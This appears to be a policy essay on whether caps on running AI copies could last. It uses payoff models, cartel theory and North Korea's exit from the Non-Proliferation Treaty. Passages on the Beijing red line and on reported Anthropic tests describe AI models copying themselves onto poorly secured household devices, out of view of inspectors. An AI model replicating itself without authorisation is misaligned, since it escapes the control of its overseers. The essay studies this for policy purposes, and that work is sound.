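# Withdrawal, hedging and erosion: whether limits on copying AI can last as the reward for breaking them grows

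## What a limit on AI copies would be, and when breaking it pays

A cap on AI copies is a proposed limit on how many instances, or copies, of an artificial intelligence (AI) system a state or company may run at the same time. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces once, at great expense, by training. After that, anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run thousands of copies at once.

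With enough chips, the owner of a capable AI model could come close to doubling their skilled workforce in a month by running more copies, which no country can do with people. Each further copy is also worth more to whoever runs it as models take on more skilled work. This makes a cap on copies attractive but hard to keep, because the gain from exceeding it grows as models improve. Governments have had the same difficulty limiting nuclear material, missile defences and computers, and their record is the best evidence on whether a cap on copies could last.

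### What counts as a copy

AI copies are harder to count than warheads. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and months later the police arrive because an AI somewhere along the chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The agent and its copies might count as eighteen AIs, because each has its own task and memory, or as one, because they all started out identical. The paper is about liability, but a treaty that allowed a state ten thousand copies would face the same question. Counting is also hard because even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world.

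Running a trained model, as opposed to training it, is called *inference*. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear definition of a single run. One run can store its results, and a different agent can pick them up later without knowing where they came from.

For this reason most proposals count hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists operations per second, memory and the links between devices as things inspectors can measure, and it treats the split between training and inference as verifiable now or soon. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a cap on the total operations an actor performs in some period from a cap on the hardware it holds. A budget of operations works like a budget of copy-days, so a party with 365 copy-days could run one copy all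 year or 365 copies for one day. A hardware cap limits how many copies can run at once, but not for how long. A cap on copies, as the term is used here, is closer to a hardware cap.

### A ban on self-copying and a cap on numbers

People who call for limits on AI copying often mean a ban on AI systems copying themselves, which is different from the limit described in this section. The best-known version came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans expressly approve and help. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

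Unlike a cap, which limits the number of copies, this red line restricts who can decide to make them. A company's staff could deliberately start a million copies without crossing it. A system that makes one copy of itself without permission crosses it, even if its owner is far below any cap.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 12 October 2026 that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto poorly secured household devices (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). In Anthropic's tests, models with under 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic expects such replication to be slow, but inspectors who count chips in data centres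 would not see copies running on household devices such as television boxes.

Neither limit binds anyone today. AGORA, a database of AI rules, misleadingly labels the Beijing statement "enacted", but scientists adopted it and it binds no state. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented it to senior Chinese officials as a proposal, and that the officials responded with enthusiasm. A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) still described red lines of this kind, including one against unauthorised self-replication, as a proposal. No cap on the number of copies appears to be in force anywhere, though some national law or licence may contain one that has been overlooked.

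Anthony Aguirre's proposal is the closest published one to a cap on copies. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he asks governments to impose a hard limit on how fast an AI system computes while running, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations per second (a made-up figure), a system of connected copies could have at most 100,000 members. Aguirre would enforce the limit partly in the chips themselves, which would connect only to chips on an approved list or stop unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. As worded, though, the limit applies to each system, so an owner could run several side by side.

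Other drafts have different targets. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the computing used to develop advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training and unmonitored chips while leaving existing models in use. It adds that once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, governments would need controls on inference too, and more invasive ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes to register every AI agent and tie it to a legal instrument, which software checks as the agent acts and which can state how many copies the agent may create. This would be a kind of cap on each agent, but it could not stop someone elsewhere from copying a model whose weights are free to download.

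### The case for limiting numbers

The argument for a cap is that when copying is easy, whatever multiplies fastest soon makes up most of the population. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observed that AIs and uploaded human minds could reproduce almost instantly, so their population might double within days. If one owner starts with 1 per cent of all copies and doubles its stock every week, while everyone else doubles theirs every two weeks, it will have as many copies as the rest of the world combined in just over thirteen weeks. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to companies and armies. He expects them to copy whichever agents win, and he thinks an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will usually beat one told never to break it. On Bostrom's account, one party's restraint does not help, because less restrained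 rivals overtake it, and he concludes that only worldwide coordination could hold the process back. Both texts are speculative, and Bostrom says explicitly that he is not predicting this outcome. A cap would also address only part of the problem, because owners could still fill their permitted places with the most ruthless copies.

### The compliance condition

Suppose two parties have agreed on a cap. Each year, each party either complies or defects by openly or secretly breaking the limit it accepted. The invented payoffs below show what a party gets in a year, depending on what both do.

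| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **Party defects** | 10 | 1 |

A party that defects alone gets 10 instead of 3, a gain of 7. It gets this only once, because the other party notices and stops complying too. The threat to do so is believable because a party facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by complying. Once both have defected, each gets 1 a year instead of 3, a permanent loss of 2 a year.

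Later years count for less, however. Let next year count 0.9 as much as this one, the year after that 0.81, and so on. The factor stands for impatience, and also for the chance that the agreement will have ended for some unrelated reason. The later loss, valued today, comes to

2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18.

The compliance condition is met when the gain from defecting now is no larger than the later loss it causes. Here the gain is 7 and the loss is 18, so the cap holds without a court or police to enforce it.

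With the same payoffs, the condition fails for any party that values next year less than 7/9 (about 0.78) as much as this one. A leader who expects to lose office soon might well be such a party. The condition can also fail when defection is secret. A defector who goes unnoticed for three years gains about 19, which exceeds the loss of about 14.6 because the loss starts only after those three years. Faster detection makes the condition easier to meet, and is one way rules can change the payoffs.

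The cap can also fail without any increase in temptation. If the parties come to believe that a world without the cap would be tolerable, worth 2.5 a year to each of them instead of 1, then the yearly loss from breaking it falls to 0.5 and the total later loss to 4.5, which is less than the gain of 7 from breaking it.

### What happens when the temptation grows

If the gain from defecting doubles every year while everything else stays fixed, it rises from 7 today to 14 next year and 28 in year 2. The gain then exceeds the later loss of 18, and the cap fails.

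The cap fails immediately, because both parties can already work out that it will be gone in year 2 whatever they do. A party that defects in year 1 therefore gains 14 and loses nothing afterwards, so the cap fails in year 1. The same reasoning then applies to the present year, even though today's gain is only 7 and the condition seemed to hold comfortably. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which powers that can see rivals are going to outcompete them may give up burdensome policies well before anyone overtakes them.

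Growth alone does not cause this. If all the payoffs grow by 5 per cent a year, the later loss is

2 × 0.945/(1 − 0.945) ≈ 34,

against a gain of 7 today. Next year both figures are 5 per cent larger, and so on, and the cap holds indefinitely. Things go wrong only when the temptation grows faster than the value of the cap, and the difference need not be dramatic. If the gain from defecting grows by 20 per cent a year while the value of the cap grows by 5, the condition first fails in year 12. Parties who were certain of those figures would again have no reason to wait.

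It is not obvious which of these cases applies to AI, because a more valuable copy changes several payoffs at once. It raises what a lone defector gets, and also what both sides get if both defect, since both would then be running more of these copies. That second effect makes the cap worth less. But if more capable copies are also more dangerous, a world without the cap looks worse every year, which makes the cap worth more. Two governments could therefore sign the same treaty and judge its prospects quite differently, since one convinced of the danger is nearer to the 5 per cent case while one that thinks the danger remote is nearer to the doubling case.

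Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) modeled a version of this problem for cartels in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. The firms keep prices high by tacit agreement, and each knows that the others will start competing if it undercuts them. Undercutting is most profitable when demand is high. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so with N firms each earning a profit P, the gain from cheating is about (N − 1) × P. The punishment is the loss of future cartel profits, which depends on average demand rather than today's. Above some level of demand, the gain exceeds the punishment, and the cartel's best response is to lower its own price until cheating no longer pays.

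In an invented example, nine firms each earn 10 in an ordinary year and could earn 20 in a boom. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and the 0.9 is the same as before. In a boom, a firm would gain 8 × 20 = 160 by cheating, but the punishment is at most 9 × 15 = 135. The cartel therefore cannot sustain the full boom profit, so it loosens its agreement enough that nobody cheats, and each firm earns about 12.9 in a boom.

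The historical evidence for this is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite railways in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices in support. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although prices in the industries with the highest margins tended to move against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

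In the model, demand varies at random from one period to the next, so high demand today does not make high demand tomorrow more likely, and booms end. AI progress brings no such return to normal, so the parties to a cap on copies would have to loosen it every year. Whether any restraint survives depends on how quickly the temptation to break the cap shrinks as it loosens. If a cap half as strict brings half the benefit and half the temptation, loosening doesn't help and the agreement unravels as before. If it brings half the benefit but only a quarter of the temptation, some restraint can last. The second assumption is plausible when the cap is close to the number of copies the parties would run anyway, because breaking it would then gain them almost nothing. But with the doubling temptation used above, the cap would have to start at about 23 per cent of full strictness and become half as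 strict each year, so it would soon restrain very little.

### Uncertain growth, and a defection that wins for good

The unravelling argument holds only if both parties know when the temptation to break the limit will become too large, and each knows that the other knows. Nobody has that knowledge about AI.

Suppose instead that the gain stays at 7, but that each year there is some chance of a breakthrough that makes the temptation to break the cap irresistible from then on. This chance leads the parties to give future years less weight. If it is 10 per cent a year, next year's compliance counts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the later loss falls from 18 to about 8.5, and the cap still holds. At 20 per cent the later loss is about 5.1 and the cap fails today, before any breakthrough. The cap stops holding when the chance reaches just under 14 per cent. A cap that would fail if the parties knew when the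 breakthrough was coming can therefore survive if they don't know, provided they think it unlikely to come next year. They must also roughly agree on the chance. A party that puts it at 5 per cent will keep complying, but has reason to worry about a partner that puts it at 25.

All of this assumes that the injured party can still punish. One defection might win for good, for example if a burst of extra copies let the defector improve its AI so quickly that nobody could catch up or retaliate. The defector would then face no later loss, so even a very patient party would defect, because it would get 10 a year for ever instead of 3. Even a modest chance of such a win is enough to make defecting the better choice. With the payoffs above, and the usual punishment if the defector fails to win for good, the threshold is just under 14 per cent. This is the same as the threshold for the yearly chance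 of a breakthrough, and the two are equal whatever the payoffs. Each party also has a reason to defect first, because the other may have made the same calculation.

A cap can survive this case only if others can stop the defector before it finishes. Whether they can depends largely on *breakout time*, the time between deciding to cross a limit and having what the limit forbids. The term comes from nuclear policy, and Scher and colleagues already apply it to AI. If breakout takes two years and inspectors notice in two months, the others have time to act. But if it takes only a weekend, because the chips are already installed and the weights already on file, punishment would come too late for the threat of it to deter anyone.

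### Whether a copy's worth is rising

The most direct measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited METR for systems that handle software tasks of nearly five hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent models' figures by up to a fifth, and later estimates of the doubling time by others are closer to four months. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

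Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. This matters for a cap because copies that can do AI research are the ones that might turn a brief defection into a lasting lead. But people supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

There is less evidence that research as a whole has sped up in a sustained way. Epoch AI's index of frontier capability, which combines many tests, has risen at a steady 14 points or so a year since September 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found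 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Because of that gap, a capability chart does not directly measure the temptation to break a limit. A horizon that doubles every few months does not show that the value of a copy doubles as quickly. The evidence does support the claim that an extra copy is worth more than it was a year ago, but not any particular rate of growth. There is also little evidence here about the chance of a decisive win, which matters more in the model above than the yearly increase.

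### Withdrawal, hedging and erosion

A cap can fail through *withdrawal*, when a party openly leaves the agreement, either under its exit clause (the article on when and how a party may leave) or in disregard of it. The party gives up the extra years of gain that secrecy would have brought, but may get legal cover and perhaps a milder response.

*Hedging* is staying within a limit while keeping the means to break it quickly. A company might run exactly the permitted number of copies and keep a warehouse of idle chips. A state that could cross a limit soon after deciding to, but has not, is a *threshold state*. Hedging may break no rule, and it could make the compliance condition either harder or easier to meet. It shortens the hedger's breakout time, which makes a sudden win more likely. But if both sides hedge, each can answer the other's defection within weeks, so a defector keeps its advantage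 only briefly and gains much less than 7.

A limit *erodes* when it loses its effect without anyone withdrawing from it, through reinterpretation, loosening or technical progress. The cartel that lowers its own price in a boom erodes its agreement on purpose, to save part of it. A cap on copies could erode without anyone intending it. If the cap limits the number of chips, and engineers halve the computing that a copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. To restore the old limit, the parties would have to negotiate a lower number of chips after getting used to running the extra copies.

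## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause and North Korea's use of it

North Korea is the only country that has ever announced it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it went on to build a nuclear arsenal. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have nuclear weapons and promise to pursue disarmament, while every other party promises not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other parties use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA calls these checks *safeguards*. The treaty had 191 parties in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. That figure still includes North Korea, which says it left in 2003.

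North Korea used Article X.1, the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues copied this clause into their draft agreement on superintelligence, so a limit on AI could have the same weaknesses.

### What a state must do to leave

Article X.1 gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

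Most of this wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compare the two clauses and assume that the drafters deliberately added the new requirements.

| Element of the clause | Test ban, 1963 | NPT, 1968 |
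|---|---|---|
| Right to leave, as an exercise of sovereignty | Yes | Yes |
| "Extraordinary events" test, which the leaving state applies | Yes | Yes |
| Three months' notice to all other parties | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Security Council | No | Yes |
| Statement of the events | No | Yes |

The drafters kept "extraordinary events" vague on purpose. For the test ban, the American and British governments had first proposed letting a state leave if another party broke the treaty, if an outsider's tests threatened its security, or if explosions took place that nobody could trace. They also wanted a leaving state to be able to call a conference of all the parties.

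The Americans needed some kind of exit clause in the test ban treaty because senators might have rejected a ban that still bound the United States after China began testing. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, held that any state could drop a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was about China, which was expected to stay outside the test ban and which tested its first bomb in 1964. The two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events", according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Bunn had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

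When the two superpowers reused the wording for the NPT, its vagueness also suited other governments. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently when NATO might dissolve, and the vague clause let them assume that the end of NATO would release them from the treaty. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal.

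Other governments tried to change the test for withdrawal, but none got the text changed. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only after a violation, or if some state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Burma wanted to add the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a ground for withdrawal, and Nigeria wanted to add a neighbour's refusal to join. Brazil wanted to let states withdraw over circumstances that had not yet arisen.

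Brazil also objected to the two additions. It argued that the Security Council should have no role in how states leave a treaty, and that some Council members might not be parties to this one. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons. The American representative replied that the Council ought to discuss anything that could affect international peace. His Soviet colleague added that the Council could do its job better if it heard the reasons directly from the departing state. Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a long history of the negotiations, saw the additions as a way to discourage hasty exits while preserving the right to withdraw.

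The drafters were mostly thinking of a state leaving because another state had broken the treaty or acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that anyone had considered a state leaving without that kind of provocation. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal after inspectors had accused it of breaking the rules itself.

### Who judges the reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty is conditional. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty either with every party's consent or in the way that the treaty allows. Several parties objected to North Korea's exit, so only the second route was open. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave only if extraordinary events concerning nuclear proliferation endanger its supreme interests. The drafters required the state to explain its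 decision to the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the drafters wanted the Council to check whether the explanation met these conditions and to delay or prevent the exit if necessary.

At the 2005 NPT review conference, the US representative called withdrawal "a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev reply that this contradicts the American position during the treaty negotiations.

Nielsen and Simpson take a position between these two. They think the words "if it decides" let the withdrawing state judge its own case, although it must have some grounds. On their reading, the Council may review the state's reasons and condemn them, but may not veto the withdrawal.

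This seems right as a reading of Article X.1 alone, since nothing in the clause allows the Council to refuse a withdrawal. But the UN Charter separately lets the Council give binding orders once it finds a threat to international peace, and in 1992 its members declared that the spread of nuclear weapons was such a threat. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) point out in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that this power does not end when the three-month notice period does.

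The legal dispute therefore matters less than it seems to. Whatever the exit clause means, the Security Council can act against a withdrawal if nine of its fifteen members vote to do so and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. If one of the five would veto action, the withdrawing state is in practice the only judge of its reasons.

### North Korea joins, and gives notice for the first time

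North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made joining a condition of supplying two reactors. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, the country could already do much without foreign help. It had trained engineers and uranium mines, and at Yongbyon it was running, or about to run, a small reactor it had built itself. In the same decade it began building a plant for *reprocessing*, or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Nuclear bombs usually use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

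The treaty also obliged North Korea to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it did not do so until April 1992. Inspections began that May. The inspectors soon found that their results did not match North Korea's declaration and concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked its power to conduct special inspections for the first time, demanding access to two waste sites. The following month North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

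North Korea justified its withdrawal by citing Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the inspectors' alleged bias. Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons. The exercise was one of many and involved no nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that bias among the inspectors, even if real, did not concern the subject matter of the treaty. This second argument is less convincing than the first, because the treaty relies on inspections.

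China would not support a Security Council order, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused. In June 1993, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice one day before it was due to take effect.

North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993 in return for talks, before the threat of force became serious. Bunn and his co-authors link the suspension to former President Jimmy Carter's visit, when the American government was considering an attack. But the International Peace Institute dates that crisis to the spring of 1994, and Carter helped to defuse it that June. The crisis began when North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without inspectors present, although the IAEA had said that it needed to examine the fuel to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made earlier.

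The talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework in autumn 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it, to let the IAEA verify the freeze, and to stay in the NPT. The United States promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making bomb material, and steps towards normal relations.

The freeze under the Agreed Framework worked for about eight years. Inspectors confirmed that North Korea was producing no plutonium, though they could never verify its original declaration. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports a widespread belief that North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but no public proof that it had built any. North Korea kept the reactor and the used fuel, so the agreement stopped the stock from growing but left the country able to resume work within months. The United States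 had in effect accepted a hedge.

### The exit of January 2003

In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The North Koreans reportedly admitted it at the meeting and later denied having admitted it. By the end of the year the fuel oil deliveries had stopped, and North Korea had removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment and told the inspectors to leave. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board asked North Korea to let the inspectors back in. Four days later North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT, effective the next day.

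North Korea justified the short notice by arguing that 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993, so only one was left. Most other governments thought the three months had to start again and would end on 10 April 2003.

Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that if the old notice was still valid, North Korea was leaving because of a military exercise held ten years earlier. Its newer complaints, that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike, might have made a better case, but they were not in the notice it relied on. In the same letter to the other parties, North Korea stated that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

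The shortcut probably made no difference to the outcome, because the Council's members did little with the full three months. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council on 12 February, and the permanent members consulted for several weeks. On 8 April China blocked a statement criticising North Korea. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before most governments thought the withdrawal would take effect. Its president told reporters that the members were concerned and would follow developments.

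China was the main obstacle, as it had been in 1993. It said criticism would complicate diplomacy. Russia also opposed involving the Council. Du Preez and Potter list several other difficulties. The Council was bitterly divided over the war in Iraq. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and which some reports linked to North Korea's missile and enrichment work, held a Council seat that year. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States got the matter onto the agenda but did not press for action.

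Christopher Ford, who ran the US State Department's non-proliferation bureau until 2021, gives a harsher explanation in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. He thinks that China and Russia tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. That fits their votes, but not everything else they did in 2003. China hosted talks with North Korea from April, Russia later joined, and Bunn and Timerbaev describe both as worried enough about a North Korean bomb to push the Americans into serious negotiations. A simpler explanation is that both border North Korea and feared a war or a collapse there more than the bomb. On either account, the governments that could have punished North Korea would have harmed some of their own interests by doing so. The payoffs in the previous section left this out because they were set on the assumption that punishing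 a defector was also in the other party's interest.

### Why nobody ruled on whether it had left

The United States, Britain and Russia are the NPT's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. In April 2003 du Preez and Potter noted that none of them had said whether North Korea was still a party. Article X.1 gives the depositaries no role in a withdrawal, since the notice goes to the parties and the Security Council. (Brazil had proposed that it should go only to the depositaries.)

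Governments also had good reasons not to volunteer an opinion on the exit. According to the International Peace Institute, if they accepted it and did nothing, they would suggest that a state may prepare for a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. If they accepted it but punished North Korea for leaving, North Korea could answer that it had only used a right the treaty gave it. Saying nothing avoided an official precedent and made it easier for North Korea to return.

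At the 2005 review conference, the chair held North Korea's nameplate aside to avoid implying either that the country was still a party or that it had left. UN documents continued to list it as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain. In May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the other parties still did not recognise the exit as legally valid.

This ambiguity did not restrain North Korea and may even have helped it. North Korea could now offer to return to the treaty in negotiations, and in September 2005 it did, promising to give up its weapons and rejoin.

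### What leaving cost

Within months of the announcement, American officials suspected that North Korea had started reprocessing the stored fuel. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons. Later that year it unloaded more fuel from its reactor, and analysts thought it could extract enough plutonium from that fuel for one to three bombs. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. The explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, compared with about fifteen kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

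The Security Council then passed Resolution 1718, which condemned the test and called for sanctions, including embargoes on certain goods. This came three years and nine months after the withdrawal, and the Council was punishing the test, not the withdrawal. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström found that withdrawing had no negative consequences for North Korea or for the United States, which had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. He adds that the duty to explain had no moderating effect in either case, and that neither government's explanation was persuasive.

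In the previous section's invented example, a defector came out ahead because it went undetected, and so unpunished, for three years. North Korea announced what it was doing and still went unpunished for more than three years because other governments could not agree on how to respond, so faster detection would not have helped.

The Security Council tightened sanctions repeatedly until 2017, and they eventually became severe. But North Korea also won concessions. In 2007 it closed its main nuclear facilities and began dismantling them, and it received fuel oil and recovered funds frozen at a bank in Macau. In 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The deal then broke down, and North Korea tested another nuclear device in May 2009.

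North Korea has now carried out six nuclear tests, the last in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 warheads in nine countries in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). SIPRI attributed about 50 of these to North Korea and thought it had material for up to 40 more. When it withdrew from the treaty, outside estimates suggested it had enough plutonium for one or two. Its leaders have kept the weapons through years of heavy sanctions, which suggests that they still consider them worth being sanctioned for.

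### Whether the temptation grew

One reading of this history is that North Korea complied while it benefited from doing so and left when the benefits stopped. The strongest evidence is the freeze, which held for about eight years while fuel oil arrived and work on the new reactors went ahead. Support for the deal then weakened in Washington, Bush named North Korea as an enemy in 2002, and the oil stopped before North Korea left the treaty.

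The other interpretation is that North Korea never meant to comply. It joined the treaty to get Soviet reactors and took more than six years to accept inspections. Inspectors caught it in a false declaration almost as soon as they arrived. If the American evidence was right, it was also working on uranium enrichment while receiving aid in return for freezing its plutonium program.

Both explanations are partly true. If North Korea had simply been waiting for a chance to build bombs, it would have had little reason to stop making plutonium for eight years. But it had apparently begun to cheat before 1992, so later changes in incentives cannot explain why it started.

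The sources do not suggest that a bomb became much more valuable to North Korea between 1994 and 2002, though its leaders may have feared an American attack more after 2001. The clearer change was that North Korea got less for staying in the treaty. This resembles the case in the previous section where the temptation to break a cap does not grow, but the cap fails because the parties no longer lose much when it ends. North Korea's exit is therefore weak evidence that limits fail when the forbidden thing becomes more valuable.

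North Korea announced its withdrawal twice, each time soon after being caught. The 1993 announcement came the month after the IAEA demanded to inspect the waste sites, and the 2003 one came three months after the Americans confronted it about enrichment. A party that has just been caught has less to lose by leaving, since staying means admitting more inspectors and perhaps losing what it has built. If the same holds for a cap on copies, better inspections would deter some cheating but would also prompt some withdrawals, so the parties would need to have a response ready before the inspectors reported anything.

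du Preez and Potter could not tell in April 2003 whether North Korea wanted a better deal or a deterrent against the United States. Its agreements in 2005 and 2007 suggest that a deal was still possible for some years. By May 2026 its UN ambassador was stating that the NPT did not bind North Korea under any circumstances, as VOA Korea's *제11차 NPT 평가회의 최종 합의 문서 채택 실패...3회 연속 무산* (2026) reported.

### Attempts to repair the clause

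Governments and experts began proposing fixes almost at once. Few wanted to rewrite Article X.1, because reopening the treaty would let every party demand other changes. Most proposals would keep the right to withdraw but make it less useful.

Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* collects several proposals from 2004 and 2005 for handling withdrawal from the treaty. Germany suggested that a state in breach of the treaty should not be able to withdraw. France wanted states that withdrew to remain responsible for earlier violations and to return the nuclear materials and equipment they had acquired as members. A UN panel proposed that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate inspection. A group of experts from Stanford and Princeton wanted everything nuclear that a withdrawing state possessed to stay under safeguards. The European Union put forward a similar package at the 2005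 review conference, which ended without any substantive agreement.

The French idea would have done little about North Korea, which had modelled its Yongbyon reactor on a British one whose design was public. Most of the fuel probably came from North Korea's own mines. A cap on AI copies would have a similar gap. A supplier could demand its chips back, but a state could return a model's weights and still keep a copy.

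The Security Council addressed withdrawal from the NPT in Resolution 1887, in September 2009. The resolution encouraged suppliers to arrange for the return of nuclear items if a customer left the treaty, and urged them to sell only to customers that accepted permanent safeguards. Ford points out that none of this is binding, and that no one had acted on any of the other proposals.

The most developed plan comes from Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards when North Korea left the treaty. According to Ford, Goldschmidt accepts that nobody can take away the treaty's right to withdraw, but wants the Security Council to settle the consequences of using it before the next case arises. A binding resolution would declare any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace. In a milder version, this would apply only to states that the IAEA had already found in violation. The resolution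 would also keep a withdrawing state's sensitive facilities under safeguards permanently, forbid it to make weapons from material that had been under inspection, and give inspectors wider powers over any state found in breach.

Such a resolution would remove one of the disputes that kept the Security Council from acting in 2003, because members would no longer have to agree on whether a withdrawal was a threat. They would still have to vote on penalties, and any permanent member could veto them. The resolution itself would also pass only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

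Ford does not expect them to give it. Iran has threatened to leave and does not want leaving to become harder. Russia and China want to protect their partners. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, regard the NPT as unfair because it allows five states to keep their nuclear weapons. They also think the nuclear powers have neglected their commitment under the treaty to pursue disarmament, and they want to keep the option of leaving.

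Ford also takes seriously the objection that some withdrawals may be justified. If the United States abandoned an ally such as Estonia or South Korea, and a nuclear-armed neighbour was about to invade, it would be hard to insist that the ally stay in the treaty and be conquered. He concludes that governments should try to deter almost every withdrawal.

Ford's own plan needs no vote at the UN. States that care about the treaty would pass national laws that automatically sanction any country that leaves after a violation. They would also put return clauses into their nuclear supply contracts and agree with their allies in advance on how to respond. Ford admits that this would be weaker than a binding resolution. Its advantage is that it would not depend on China or Russia, though they would also be the countries most likely to keep trading with a country that left.

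### What the 2026 review conference did

The United Nations listed measures to address withdrawal among the subjects for the NPT review conference of April and May 2026. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper from a group that now has eleven member countries, included "discouraging withdrawal" among its concerns. The United States, Japan and South Korea jointly asked the conference to call on North Korea to return to the treaty.

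An early draft of the final document did so, and also stated that North Korea could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The paragraph on North Korea was missing from the last draft, apparently because Russia objected, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The document still failed, because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, and the conference president decided not to put the text forward.

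It was the third review conference in a row to end this way. The parties adopted a procedural report but nothing on withdrawal. They agreed to hold the next conference in 2031, twenty-eight years after North Korea's exit.

### How much a notice period would protect

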